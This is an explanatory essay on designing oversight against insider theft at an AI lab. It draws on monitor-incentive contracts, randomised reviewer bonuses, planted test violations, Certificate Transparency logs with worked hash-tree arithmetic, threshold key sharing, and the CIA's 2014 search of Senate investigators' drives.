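In the 2010 draft of the article, Rahman imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for either answer, he will give that answer without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count to know which answer will earn his wage.

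Suppose counting costs Bob c in effort, Ann takes money with probability s, and she pays R for a correct report. Assume for now that nobody else steals. If Bob counts, he earns R − c. If he doesn't count and always reports "no mismatch", he is right whenever Ann hasn't touched the till, so he earns (1 − s)R on average. Counting is worthwhile when R − c is at least (1 − s)R, which simplifies to sR ≥ c. If counting costs $50 and Ann tests him on 5% of nights, R must be at least $1,000. (Bob could also report a mismatch every night, but he would be right only 5% of the time.)

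That is far too much to pay for counting a till, and Bob could collect $950 a night on average without counting. Under the formal contract in Rahman's draft, Ann pays much less because the two correct answers earn different amounts. For the till, she would pay c/s when Bob catches a test and c/(1 − s) when he correctly reports no mismatch. With the same figures, these are $1,000 and $52.63, or $100 a night on average if he counts. After subtracting $50 for his effort, Bob is left with the same $50 he could expect from giving either answer without counting, so Ann needs to add only a little more to make counting the better choice.

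| Share of nights with a test | Average pay if every correct report earns the same | Reward for catching a test | Reward for a correct "no mismatch" | Average pay with the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50.51 | $100 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $52.63 | $100 |
| 20% | $250 | $250 | $62.50 | $100 |

Rare tests therefore need very large prizes, and Rahman acknowledges that real employers may not be able to pay them. The payments can also represent future benefits, such as keeping a good job. Ann can't stop testing altogether, because Bob would then have no reason to count. But a test needn't do any damage. Rahman suggests that an owner could ask a worker to change the colour of his socks and pay the monitor for noticing.

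If somebody else really robs the till on a night when Ann took nothing, the contract pays Bob nothing for honestly reporting the mismatch. He should still report it if he thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it is a test, because catching a test pays much more than a correct "no mismatch". A sensible employer would also pay for real discoveries, once somebody independent had confirmed them.

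Rahman argues that tests like these end the regress of oversight because Bob loses money on any shortcut that makes his reports less accurate. Nobody has to detect a shortcut that keeps his reports just as accurate, such as weighing the coins instead of counting them, because it still catches thieves. In the abstract of a 2009 draft, Rahman concluded that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor". But Bob still has to trust Ann. She could take the money, hear him report a mismatch, and then avoid paying him by denying that she took it. Rahman's model assumes that she keeps her promises. In a real restaurant, she could write down whether she took money, seal the note in an envelope, and leave it with somebody they both trust before Bob counts.

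### When somebody gives away the answer

In Rahman's fuller example, the owner usually tells a worker named Friday to work but occasionally tells him, in secret, to be idle. A monitor named Robinson has to report whether Friday worked. If Friday tells Robinson his instructions in advance, Robinson can earn his pay without looking, and Friday can be idle on other days too. Rahman shows that a modified contract can remove Friday's reason to share his instructions for free, but it can't stop Robinson from buying them. With the till's figures, they would be worth up to $50 a time to Robinson, the value of the effort they save him.

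Leaks of this kind seem to have spoiled tests at American airports. The TSA tests checkpoints by sending people through with prohibited items, and local staff used to run these tests. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and GAO reports that screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials had already doubted that the local tests were staying secret, because some airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests. Screeners can also spot a test without a leak if they recognise the tester, and officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap between the contractor's results and the local ones later narrowed, which TSA officials put down to better communication with the people running the local tests.

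A culprit can also pay the monitor to keep quiet about a real offence. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest hiding from the culprit how much the monitor stands to lose by lying. Suppose an employee would gain $10,000 from a theft and lose $40,000 if the monitor reported it. The employer gives the monitor a bonus, discovers 10% of false reports, and takes the bonus back when it does. A monitor with a $50,000 bonus expects to lose $5,000 by lying, so will lie for a slightly larger bribe. To raise the smallest bribe the monitor would accept to $10,000, the employee's whole gain, the employer would have to give every monitor a $100,000 bonus.

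Now suppose that the employer secretly gives $100,000 to a randomly chosen quarter of the monitors and nothing to the rest. A token bribe would work three times out of four, but the employee would have a one in four chance of losing $40,000, an expected loss that cancels the $10,000 gain. A $10,000 bribe would work on any monitor but would use up the whole gain. Either way, the employee gains nothing on average from the theft, and the average bonus has fallen from $100,000 to $25,000. With many bonus levels instead of two, Ortner and Chassang's formula lowers the average to about $13,700.

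New York police did something similar in Operation Ampscam. Officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who had heard of the operation could no longer assume that a small bribe would work.

The calculation depends on monitors being unable to prove what they earn, because culprits who saw their payslips would know whom to bribe. Random bonuses can also backfire if culprits are already unsure how reluctant each monitor is to lie. A lab would probably not want to pay people very different amounts for the same job, but Ortner and Chassang note that the same mathematics applies to scrutiny. Each Monday, the lab could privately tell each reviewer whether it would back-check 5% or 50% of their decisions that week. This would make it harder to buy a reviewer's silence, though it wouldn't stop anybody from leaking the test schedule.

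### Reporting without retaliation

A monitor who refuses a bribe may still give in to a threat. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that an employer can weaken threats by acting on reports less predictably. Suppose that a company investigates every manager whom an employee accuses, and 1% of the others. A corrupt manager threatens to punish the employee if an investigation begins. Reporting then raises the employee's chance of punishment from 1% to 100%. The manager loses little by making the threat, because a frightened employee stays silent and the manager has to carry it out only 1% of the time.

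If the company instead investigates 60% of accused managers and 20% of the others, a report raises the chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points. The manager would also have to carry out the threat a fifth of the time against an employee who had kept quiet, which takes effort and may attract attention. But the company also investigates more innocent managers and lets some accused ones go. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first finding a ratio between the two investigation rates that makes people willing to complain, then raising both rates while keeping that ratio.

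A field experiment supports the idea that this kind of cover encourages people to speak up. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had made one. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from a starting rate of 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment rose by 271% from 1.8%. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* describes a sample of 2,245 workers, randomly divided among nine versions of the survey. Planted tests could give a reviewer at a lab similar cover, because a reviewer who flags a colleague's session can say that it looked like a test.

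### Planted violations in a lab's logs

If the eight members of a lab's insider-risk team review 200 privileged sessions a week, one reviewer to a session, and 5% of those sessions are tests, the team gets ten tests a week and 520 a year, or 65 for each reviewer. At the European airport, even 100 tests were too few to justify consequences for an individual. The lab should therefore use a year's results to judge the team and its methods, and be slow to punish one member for a low score.

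Volunteers could test the reviewers by doing harmless versions of what a thief might do, such as copying a decoy file labelled as model weights or using break-glass access when there is no emergency. The ordinary logging system would record these acts like any others. This would be safer than inventing log entries, because anyone able to write false entries could also frame a colleague. An internal auditor, rather than a security engineer, could plan the tests, because the reviewers check security engineers' sessions too.

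Tests also make it easier to hide a real theft. A thief could claim to be running a test, or a reviewer could assume that a theft was probably a test and ignore it. To prevent this, the auditor could list every test in advance, with its time, account and file, and send the list's fingerprint to an outside accountant, as with the random draws for review. Anything missing from the list would count as real. Reviewers would report everything suspicious, and the auditor would tell them within minutes whether it was a test, so that they didn't lock staff out of company systems unnecessarily. If it wasn't a test, they would have to start a full investigation. No test should ever touch the real weights, because the auditor could still list their own theft as a test beforehand.

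Tests like these probably wouldn't upset many people, because they don't tempt anybody to do wrong. The airport screeners in the study knew about the test images, and a lab's staff should know about its tests too. But these tests mainly catch laziness, because a reviewer working with a thief can report every decoy and ignore only the session the thief has mentioned. Assigning reviewers at random, as Gujarat did with its auditors, would make this harder.

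To catch a corrupt reviewer, the lab would have to test for corruption, for example by having someone pretend to be a thief and offer a bribe. Hurwicz's sting operation and Operation Ampscam both targeted corruption. Police departments have also dropped wallets containing marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. If an office ran such tests, people might wonder whether a colleague who asks for a small favour is working for management, and stop helping one another. A lab would probably do better to test only reviewers it has specific doubts about, though it would lose much of the deterrent effect on everyone else.

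Most of the remaining trust is in the few people who know the test schedule. A thief among them could share the schedule with the reviewers as a favour, without mentioning any theft. The reviewers could then catch every test and skip everything else. The thief would need no knowing accomplice, so the collusion threshold would be one. Each volunteer should therefore know only about their own test.

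To detect a leak, the lab could have two people plan tests separately, one of them from an outside firm. If reviewers caught 95% of the first planner's tests and 60% of the second's, either the first set was easier or somebody had leaked it. The TSA's contractor revealed the weakness of the local tests in a similar way. The comparison works only if neither planner knows the other's schedule and whoever compares the results has no reason to hide a gap.

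## Records held by outsiders: Certificate Transparency

Random review and planted tests fail if an administrator can delete a log entry before anyone reads it. A lab can guard against this with an external co-holder, an outside party that keeps its own copy or fingerprint of a record so that insiders can't alter it unnoticed. The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Each log is a transparency log, an append-only record that lets anyone detect changes to past entries.

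### The DigiNotar breach

When a browser connects to google.com, it has to check that the computer at the other end belongs to Google. That computer presents a certificate, a digital document that ties the name google.com to a cryptographic key. The certificate carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation whose job is to check who controls a site before vouching for it. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept.

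As *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) explains, the weakness is that every authority at the root of this system can certify any site. Google might choose its own authority carefully, but browsers would also accept a certificate for google.com from any other authority on the list, so users had to trust all of them. If a browser accepts 100 authorities and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 63%.

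In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. On July 1 the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on July 10 produced the first false one. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, cancelled the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. On August 28 somebody publicly posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not cancelled. Attackers had been using it for weeks to pose as Google and intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran.

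*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) identified 531 false certificates, but the investigators could not be sure they had found them all. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them, so a suspicious entry was weak evidence and the absence of one proved nothing. Nobody outside DigiNotar, including Google, had a record of the certificates it had signed.

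### Receipts for every certificate

Certificate Transparency gives outsiders that record. Google opened the first log in March 2013, according to the project's history at certificate.transparency.dev. Three Google engineers published the specification that June (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013, *Certificate Transparency*).

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate, and the browser rejects any certificate that lacks them. According to Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs receipts from two logs and a longer-lived one needs three, and at least two different organisations must run those logs. (A copy of Chrome that has gone 70 days without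 a fresh list of approved logs stops enforcing the rule.)

The logs record certificates without checking whether they are genuine, so Google, or a monitoring service it hires, has to read the logs and look for certificates in Google's name that Google never requested.

### A four-entry log by hand

A log would be of little use if its operator could quietly remove an embarrassing entry. Certificate Transparency prevents this with a hash tree, which is built from the kind of fingerprint described earlier. The operator calculates a fingerprint for each entry, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. The operator then signs that fingerprint and publishes it as a summary.

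Real fingerprints are too long to calculate by hand, so suppose they have two digits and four entries have the fingerprints 12, 47, 31 and 64. To combine two fingerprints, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits.

| Fingerprint of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365 | 65 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 31 + 7 × 64 = 541 | 41 |
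| The whole log | 3 × 65 + 7 × 41 = 482 | 82 |

Suppose a reader has the third certificate and the signed summary, 82, and wants proof that the log includes that certificate. The reader calculates the certificate's fingerprint, 31, and the operator supplies two more numbers, 64 and 65. Combining 31 with 64 gives 41, and combining 65 with 41 gives 82, which matches the signed summary. The reader doesn't need to see the other entries. Each doubling of the log adds only one number to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20. A real fingerprint is 32 bytes, so that proof is about 640 bytes.

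A similar proof shows that the earlier entries have not changed. Suppose the reader saved the log's summary, 65, when the log had only two entries. The log now has four entries and a summary of 82. The operator supplies 41, the fingerprint of the two new entries. Combining 65 with 41 gives 82, so the new log still begins with the same two entries.

If the operator had replaced the second entry with one whose fingerprint was 58, the first pair would have come to 42 and the whole log to 13. The reader would combine 65 with 41, get 82, and see that it didn't match 13. Under this toy rule the operator could still cheat by supplying 74 instead of 41, because 3 × 65 + 7 × 74 is 713, which also ends in 13. Real logs use the SHA-256 function, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find such a number for it.

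### Showing different histories to different readers

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log instead of altering it. The operator would show a victim's browser a version that includes a false certificate for the victim's bank, and show the bank a version without it. Each version would be append-only and have valid proofs, so neither the browser nor the bank would detect the fraud on its own.

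The signatures make this risky for the operator. If the victim and the bank ever compared summaries, they would have two signed ones that couldn't both be true, and anyone could check them. Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who audits the logs to exchange summaries this way, which they called gossiping. But according to Kong and colleagues, nobody has standardised or deployed a way to do it.

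A more organised solution uses witnesses. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last summary it signed for each log, and co-signs a new one only if the operator proves that the new log extends the old one. A witness that had signed 82 for the four-entry log would refuse to sign 13 for a log of the same length. If browsers accepted only co-signed summaries, the operator would have to deceive or recruit the witnesses to keep a separate version for one victim.

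Witnessing takes few resources, because a witness stores very little and never reads the entries. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a witness that its small team of operators has load-tested with 50,000 logs. A witness can verify that a log's history hasn't changed, but it can't detect whether an entry is fraudulent.

### What the logs have caught

On September 14, 2015, Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the Certificate Transparency logs and announced the discovery four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the site owners' knowledge. Sleevi reported in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found several more questionable certificates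 using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". The total exceeded 100, according to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*.

Unlike in the DigiNotar case, Google could check Symantec's account against a record that Symantec couldn't edit. In 2017 Andrew Ayer, who founded the monitoring company SSLMate, found more than 100 other certificates that Symantec had not properly checked, and all the major platforms eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. A similar discovery in 2018 led Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to stop trusting another certificate authority, Certinomis.

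But these successes depended on someone checking the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the infrastructure company Cloudflare. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake during internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare missed them, even though it runs logs itself and alerts its customers to this kind of problem.

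In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare wrote, "We failed three times." Its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, and it hadn't turned alerts on for all its domains because it received too many to review by hand. Staff also mishandled two private reports before they noticed a message on a public mailing list. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

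In another case, somebody obtained a certificate for the messaging service jabber.ru and used it to intercept messages. German law enforcement is suspected. According to *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* (Ristic, 2026), that certificate was in the logs too, but nobody was watching for it. Ristic works for a company that sells monitoring, so he has a reason to stress such cases. He also points out that the logs may still deter some attackers, because a false certificate stays on the public record and the attacker can't know whether the owner is watching.

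Customers can stop paying attention to certificate monitoring if it sends too many routine alerts. Cloudflare used to alert customers to every routine certificate renewal, and one who switched the feature off admitted that they had stopped reading the alerts. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, by Yang and Nakarikanti, describes the company's solution, which now covers more than 650,000 domains. Cloudflare records the key of every certificate it orders for a customer. When a certificate appears in a public log, Cloudflare's software checks for a matching key and alerts the customer only if it finds none.

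### When the logs themselves fail

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four of these, the operator published inconsistent summaries, as a dishonest operator keeping two histories would. All four seem to have been accidents. One operator reused a real log's key for a test log, another botched a recovery, and a third connected a test log to a real log's storage, which damaged two logs. Ayer attributes two other failures to cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory.

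Chrome responds to nearly every kind of log incident as if it were deliberate, without trying to work out whether the operator meant to cheat. It can do this because each certificate has receipts from more than one log, according to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*. When Chrome retired a log called Yeti 2025 in July 2025, earlier receipts from it still counted as long as the certificate also had one from a log still in service (*Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). That September, IPng Networks retired one of its own logs about two weeks after opening it, because a software bug had put incorrect data into two entries (van Pelt, 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*).

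This strictness depends largely on Google, whose security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). The logs are also less independent than Chrome's rule suggests. Kong and colleagues counted only six log operators, and the certificate authorities choose which logs to use. In April 2026, *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) reported that DigiCert and Sectigo, two authorities that run logs, were each using their own logs and Google's. If either became dishonest, it could supply one of the two receipts itself and would need only one other operator to collude.

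Witnesses might fix part of this, but they are not yet protecting browser users. In 2026 Google was running witnesses for development and staging (rehearsal before real use) and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks had test and staging witnesses but no launch date for its production one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness, whose operators warn that it is likely to run into bugs.

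Logging is becoming harder to avoid. Most software other than browsers still ignores the logs, according to Ristic, but Chrome's rules now require certificate authorities to log a draft of each certificate. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026) proposes building public logging into the certificate itself.

### Three holders out of five

An outside holder may be dishonest or unreachable during a theft. A lab can reduce both risks by sharing control among several holders. For example, it could encrypt a full copy of its audit log, store the copy outside the company, and split the key into five shares, so that any three holders could rebuild the key but two couldn't read any of the log.

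Suppose also that each holder independently has a 10% chance of being corruptible. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance that exactly three are corruptible is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to about 0.9%. If each holder is reachable 90% of the time, the same arithmetic gives a chance of about 99.1% that at least three can be reached. A single holder would have a 10% chance of being corruptible and a 90% chance of being reachable.

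| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Chance that enough can be reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 59.0% |

These figures would be much worse if the holders shared a cause of corruption, such as a single buyer approaching all five.

Readers need signatures from more than a simple majority of witnesses. If they require three out of five, a dishonest operator needs only one corrupt witness, who can sign one history with two honest witnesses and a conflicting history with the other two. The chance that at least one of the five is corrupt is 41%. If readers require four signatures, any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, so the operator needs three corrupt witnesses, and the chance of that is 0.9%. But at least four witnesses are reachable at once only 91.9%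 of the time.

Kong and colleagues propose that monitors compare what each log has sent them before they jointly sign anything, so that an operator can't mislead the honest monitors by sending them different records. Their prototype has 32 monitors and still works if up to eight are corrupt.

### A lab's log of privileged actions

Suppose an AI lab's staff carry out 200 privileged sessions a week and each session produces 100 log entries, or about a million entries a year in total. Every minute, the lab's software could calculate a summary of the log and send it to outside holders. A year of these summaries would take up only about 17 megabytes. An administrator who deleted an entry after a summary covering it had been sent could no longer produce a log that matched the outsiders' summaries.

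An outsider with only the summaries could prove that records were missing but couldn't restore them. If Ubiquiti had sent out fingerprints before Nickolas Sharp shortened its log retention, investigators would have known that the old entries were gone but would have needed a full copy to read them. So at least one outsider should have a full copy, perhaps encrypted as described above.

The lab's accountants are an obvious choice of outsider because they already handle its secrets, but they also want to keep it as a client. An insurer that covers the lab against theft would have a strong reason to look for tampering after a claim. A regulator would depend less on the lab's goodwill, but spies would be drawn to a government office that held full copies of several labs' logs. A rival lab has the most to gain from exposing a cover-up. It should receive only summaries, because the entries would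 show what its competitor was building, but it could still act as a witness, and the two labs could witness each other's logs.

Fingerprints can reveal what other entries say. When the lab proves to an investigator that one entry is in the log, the proof includes the fingerprint of the neighbouring entry, just as the proof for entry 3 in the worked example included 64. An entry like "J. Smith opened the weights folder at 14:02" is short enough to guess, so the investigator could fingerprint likely entries until one matched. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before fingerprinting it. The number of entries also shows how busy the lab is, and a sudden jump might hint at an emergency.

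A fully public log would probably reveal too much. Some of DigiCert's customers used to ask it to keep certificates out of the public logs because site names alone could reveal a new brand or the layout of a network. Apple publishes a log of the software that runs on some of its servers, but it doesn't record what individual employees do.

An outside log helps only if events enter it. Most browsers reject a certificate that isn't logged, so an attacker with a false certificate has a strong reason to log it. A lab has to create a similar reason. The system that stores the model weights could refuse every request that lacks a signed receipt from an outside log. As with Chrome, the lab might accept receipts from any two of several logs, so that one log's failure wouldn't lock everyone out. If the lab allowed emergency access without a receipt, a thief would probably use that route.

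An administrator who can change the weight store's software can still remove the check. Someone could also take a disk out of a server, photograph a screen or hide a recorder behind a television without creating a log entry. The lab's remaining need for trust is therefore concentrated at the point where events enter the log. Giving a second team control over that point would raise the number of people needed to make an unlogged copy from one to two, provided that neither team could change the software alone. The lab would still have to trust whoever wrote the software and the staff who guard the machines.

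A lab that kept such a log would also be trusting somebody to read the entries. transparency.dev's article *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that a log's operator is behaving from checking whether its entries are evidence of wrongdoing, and warns that people often forget some of the checks because they believe the log is already verified. Outside copies of the FBI's logs would not have exposed Robert Hanssen while nobody was reading them. Peter Williams, a general manager at Trenchant, had permission to use the network he stole from, so even a perfect log might have shown only that he opened files.

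The lab could adapt Cloudflare's filter to compare each entry with the list of approved work, so that people review only unapproved actions. But a manager like Williams could approve his own work, so someone else would need to control the list.

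## Inspectors general and legislative committees: overseeing US intelligence agencies

Anyone who reviews secret logs must have access to the secrets but must not answer only to the people who keep them. The United States has faced this problem with its intelligence agencies for decades. Voters can't read the CIA's files, so inspectors general and the House and Senate intelligence committees read them on voters' behalf. An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates it, and reports to its head and to Congress. The committees are made up of members of Congress, who work outside the agencies and see secrets that most of their colleagues don't.

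Both forms of oversight grew out of the scandals of the 1970s. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church documented CIA plots to kill foreign leaders and the FBI's harassment of Martin Luther King. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978. The idea for it came out of Watergate, according to a federal judge's ruling reported by The Washington Times (2025). The CIA's director chose the agency's inspector general until a 1989 law gave the appointment to the president, with the Senate's consent.

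### Powers and limits

| | CIA inspector general | House and Senate intelligence committees |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All CIA staff and records | Agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" |
| Subpoenas | Can demand documents from outside the government, and needs no subpoena for documents inside it | Can demand documents and testimony, though a court fight with the executive can take years |
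| Money | Has a separate account in the intelligence budget | Authorise the agencies' spending |
| Reports | To the director, who must forward regular reports to the committees | To the House and Senate, mostly in secret |
| Removal | By the president, who must give the committees 30 days' notice and reasons | Party leaders choose the members, and voters can unseat them |

Both forms of oversight have limits. The CIA's director can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must tell the congressional intelligence committees why within seven days. The president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. If the Senate committee wants to disclose classified information and the president objects, the full Senate has to vote on it.

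The Senate originally limited members of its intelligence committee to eight years, partly so that they wouldn't grow too close to the agencies. It dropped the limit in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission argued that members needed time to build expertise.

### Patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to oversee an agency. In police-patrol oversight, legislators choose a sample of the agency's work and inspect it for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they write rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain, and they act when they receive complaints.

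McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress does little patrolling because legislators sensibly prefer alarms, not because they neglect oversight, as critics had charged. A patrol spends most of its time on innocent conduct and misses any violation outside its sample. Alarms lead legislators to problems that voters already care about, and other people do most of the searching.

But oversight that relies on complaints works badly for secret agencies. A farmer knows when the government has refused a subsidy, whereas people whose phone records an agency has secretly collected don't know they have anything to complain about. Overseers have to learn of the problem from an employee or a leak.

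Suppose 50 people know about an illegal programme and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If only five people know, it falls to about 10%, so an agency can make a report less likely by telling fewer people. An inspector who examines a random fifth of all programmes would have a 20% chance of examining this one however few people knew, but only if it was on the list the inspector sampled from. At the same 2% chance per person, a secret known only to the eight members of a lab's insider-risk team would have about a 15% chance of being reported.

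A 1998 law gives intelligence employees a protected way to report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a whole, judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and they received it within weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

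Committee members can find it hard to alert the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the secret collection of phone records but couldn't lawfully contradict him. The public learned of the program that June from Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked the agency's documents. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

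### The search of the Senate's drives

In January 2014 CIA staff searched computer drives used by Senate investigators who were examining the CIA. The investigation was prompted by news in 2007 that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. In 2009 the Senate committee decided to examine the whole programme of secret detention and interrogation, which grew into a systematic review of more than six million pages.

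The investigators worked in a CIA building, on a CIA network called RDINet, because the agency would not let the unredacted files leave. According to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014), the CIA owned and maintained the equipment and monitored all activity on it. A banner at each login warned users that they had "no expectation of privacy".

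The Senate had asked for a separate drive that only its people could open, except for CIA technicians who would not share what they saw. Leon Panetta, then the CIA director, replied that CIA staff would also need access for tasks such as loading documents. Both sides drafted or proposed terms but never signed an agreement. In May 2010 the CIA removed 926 documents from the Senate's side without warning, saying it had put them there before checking whether they were privileged. The White House later agreed that the agency should have told the Senate first.

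In late 2013 a CIA lawyer began to suspect that Senate investigators had copies of the Panetta Review, a set of internal summaries that the CIA considered privileged. According to several accounts cited by Just Security, a legal website, the CIA conceded in the summaries that it had deceived policymakers about torture for years. A draft of the Senate's report contained strikingly similar language.

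Around January 9, 2014, technicians used administrator rights to search the whole network and found the summaries on the Senate's side. The lawyer then asked the CIA's monitoring team whether Senate staff had opened or printed them. John Brennan, by then the CIA's director, ordered a halt on January 14 and proposed a joint review, which the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, declined. The CIA's Office of Security continued its own review anyway, searching all the majority staff's emails on the network for keywords and reading some of them.

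On February 7 the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Feinstein told the Senate in March that he had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the detention programme, and that her committee's study named him more than 1,600 times. An access rule like the one that might have caught Peter Williams at Trenchant would have needed an extra clause in this case, barring people whose own conduct is under investigation from accusing the investigators.

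### Two verdicts

The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, opened an investigation on January 30 and finished it in July. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the Senate's drives or caused others to do so. It also found that the accusation against the Senate staff had no sound factual basis, because its author had received inaccurate information, and that the three technicians had shown "a lack of candor" in interviews. The Justice Department declined to criminally investigate either side, partly because the computers were on a CIA network subject to the agency's monitoring, a Senate aide told the Associated Press in a story carried by PBS.

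Brennan apologised privately to the committee's leaders. He also drafted a letter of apology but never signed or sent it, according to VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*. In August he appointed an accountability board to decide whether to discipline the five. Evan Bayh, a former senator who had sat on the intelligence committee, chaired it. The other members were Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, and three senior career CIA officers, according to a statement by Bayh published by the CIA (2015).

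The board found that all five people under review had acted reasonably and recommended no discipline. It concluded that reading the five emails was inappropriate but happened through poor communication, and that none of the five people was responsible. It also rejected the finding about candour, because Buckley's office had no recording or transcript of its interviews with the technicians and nobody could tell what it had asked them.

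The main disagreement was over what the CIA and the Senate committee had agreed in 2009. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) treats the letters between Panetta and Feinstein as a common understanding that the Senate's drives were "walled-off" and that CIA technicians could enter them only to administer the network. The board thought the two sides had no clear understanding about what to do after a suspected security breach. It noted that CIA staff had often searched the Senate's side for documents, sometimes because Senate staff asked them to.

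The board's argument is fairly strong for the earliest searches, which checked whether certain CIA documents were there. The CIA had told colleagues in 2010 that it would limit itself to such checks. Past practice is a much weaker defence for finding out which investigators had opened the documents, and it is no defence for reading their emails. The CIA also benefited from the missing agreement, although the Senate had been equally willing to start without one.

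Nobody independent examined both the CIA and the Senate staff. Buckley's investigation covered only CIA staff. According to the passage quoted in emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015), he found that the search tool the CIA had supplied ignored access restrictions from 2009 to April 2013, and that a Senate staff member had reported a fault in it in November 2012. The Office of Security's analysts found that one Senate user had opened at least 166 restricted files and that four others had received copies, but they didn't establish how that user had found the files.

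The CIA accepted the board's recommendations, which included a signed agreement for any future network shared with another branch of government and better interview records for the inspector general, but it disciplined nobody. In *Wyden Statement on CIA Accountability Board Report on Agency's Secret Search*, Sen. Ron Wyden called it "incredible" that nobody had faced consequences. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reported that Buckley was by then about to leave the agency.

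Despite all this, the Senate committee published the summary of its study in December 2014. The episode had become public because Feinstein could speak about it on the Senate floor. But the investigators had depended on the CIA for their desks, files and email, so a single technician with administrator rights could spy on almost everything they had collected without an accomplice.

### Expertise and capture

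Defenders of the system point out that an outsider without a clearance could not have discovered much of this. Buckley's staff could question CIA technicians and examine a classified network, and they produced a critical report on their own agency in under six months. Another CIA inspector general, John Helgerson, reported in 2004 that interrogators were using techniques nobody had approved, years before the public knew the details. The Justice Department's inspector general used secret files to reconstruct how the FBI failed to catch Robert Hanssen, and the FBI made progress on most of the resulting recommendations.

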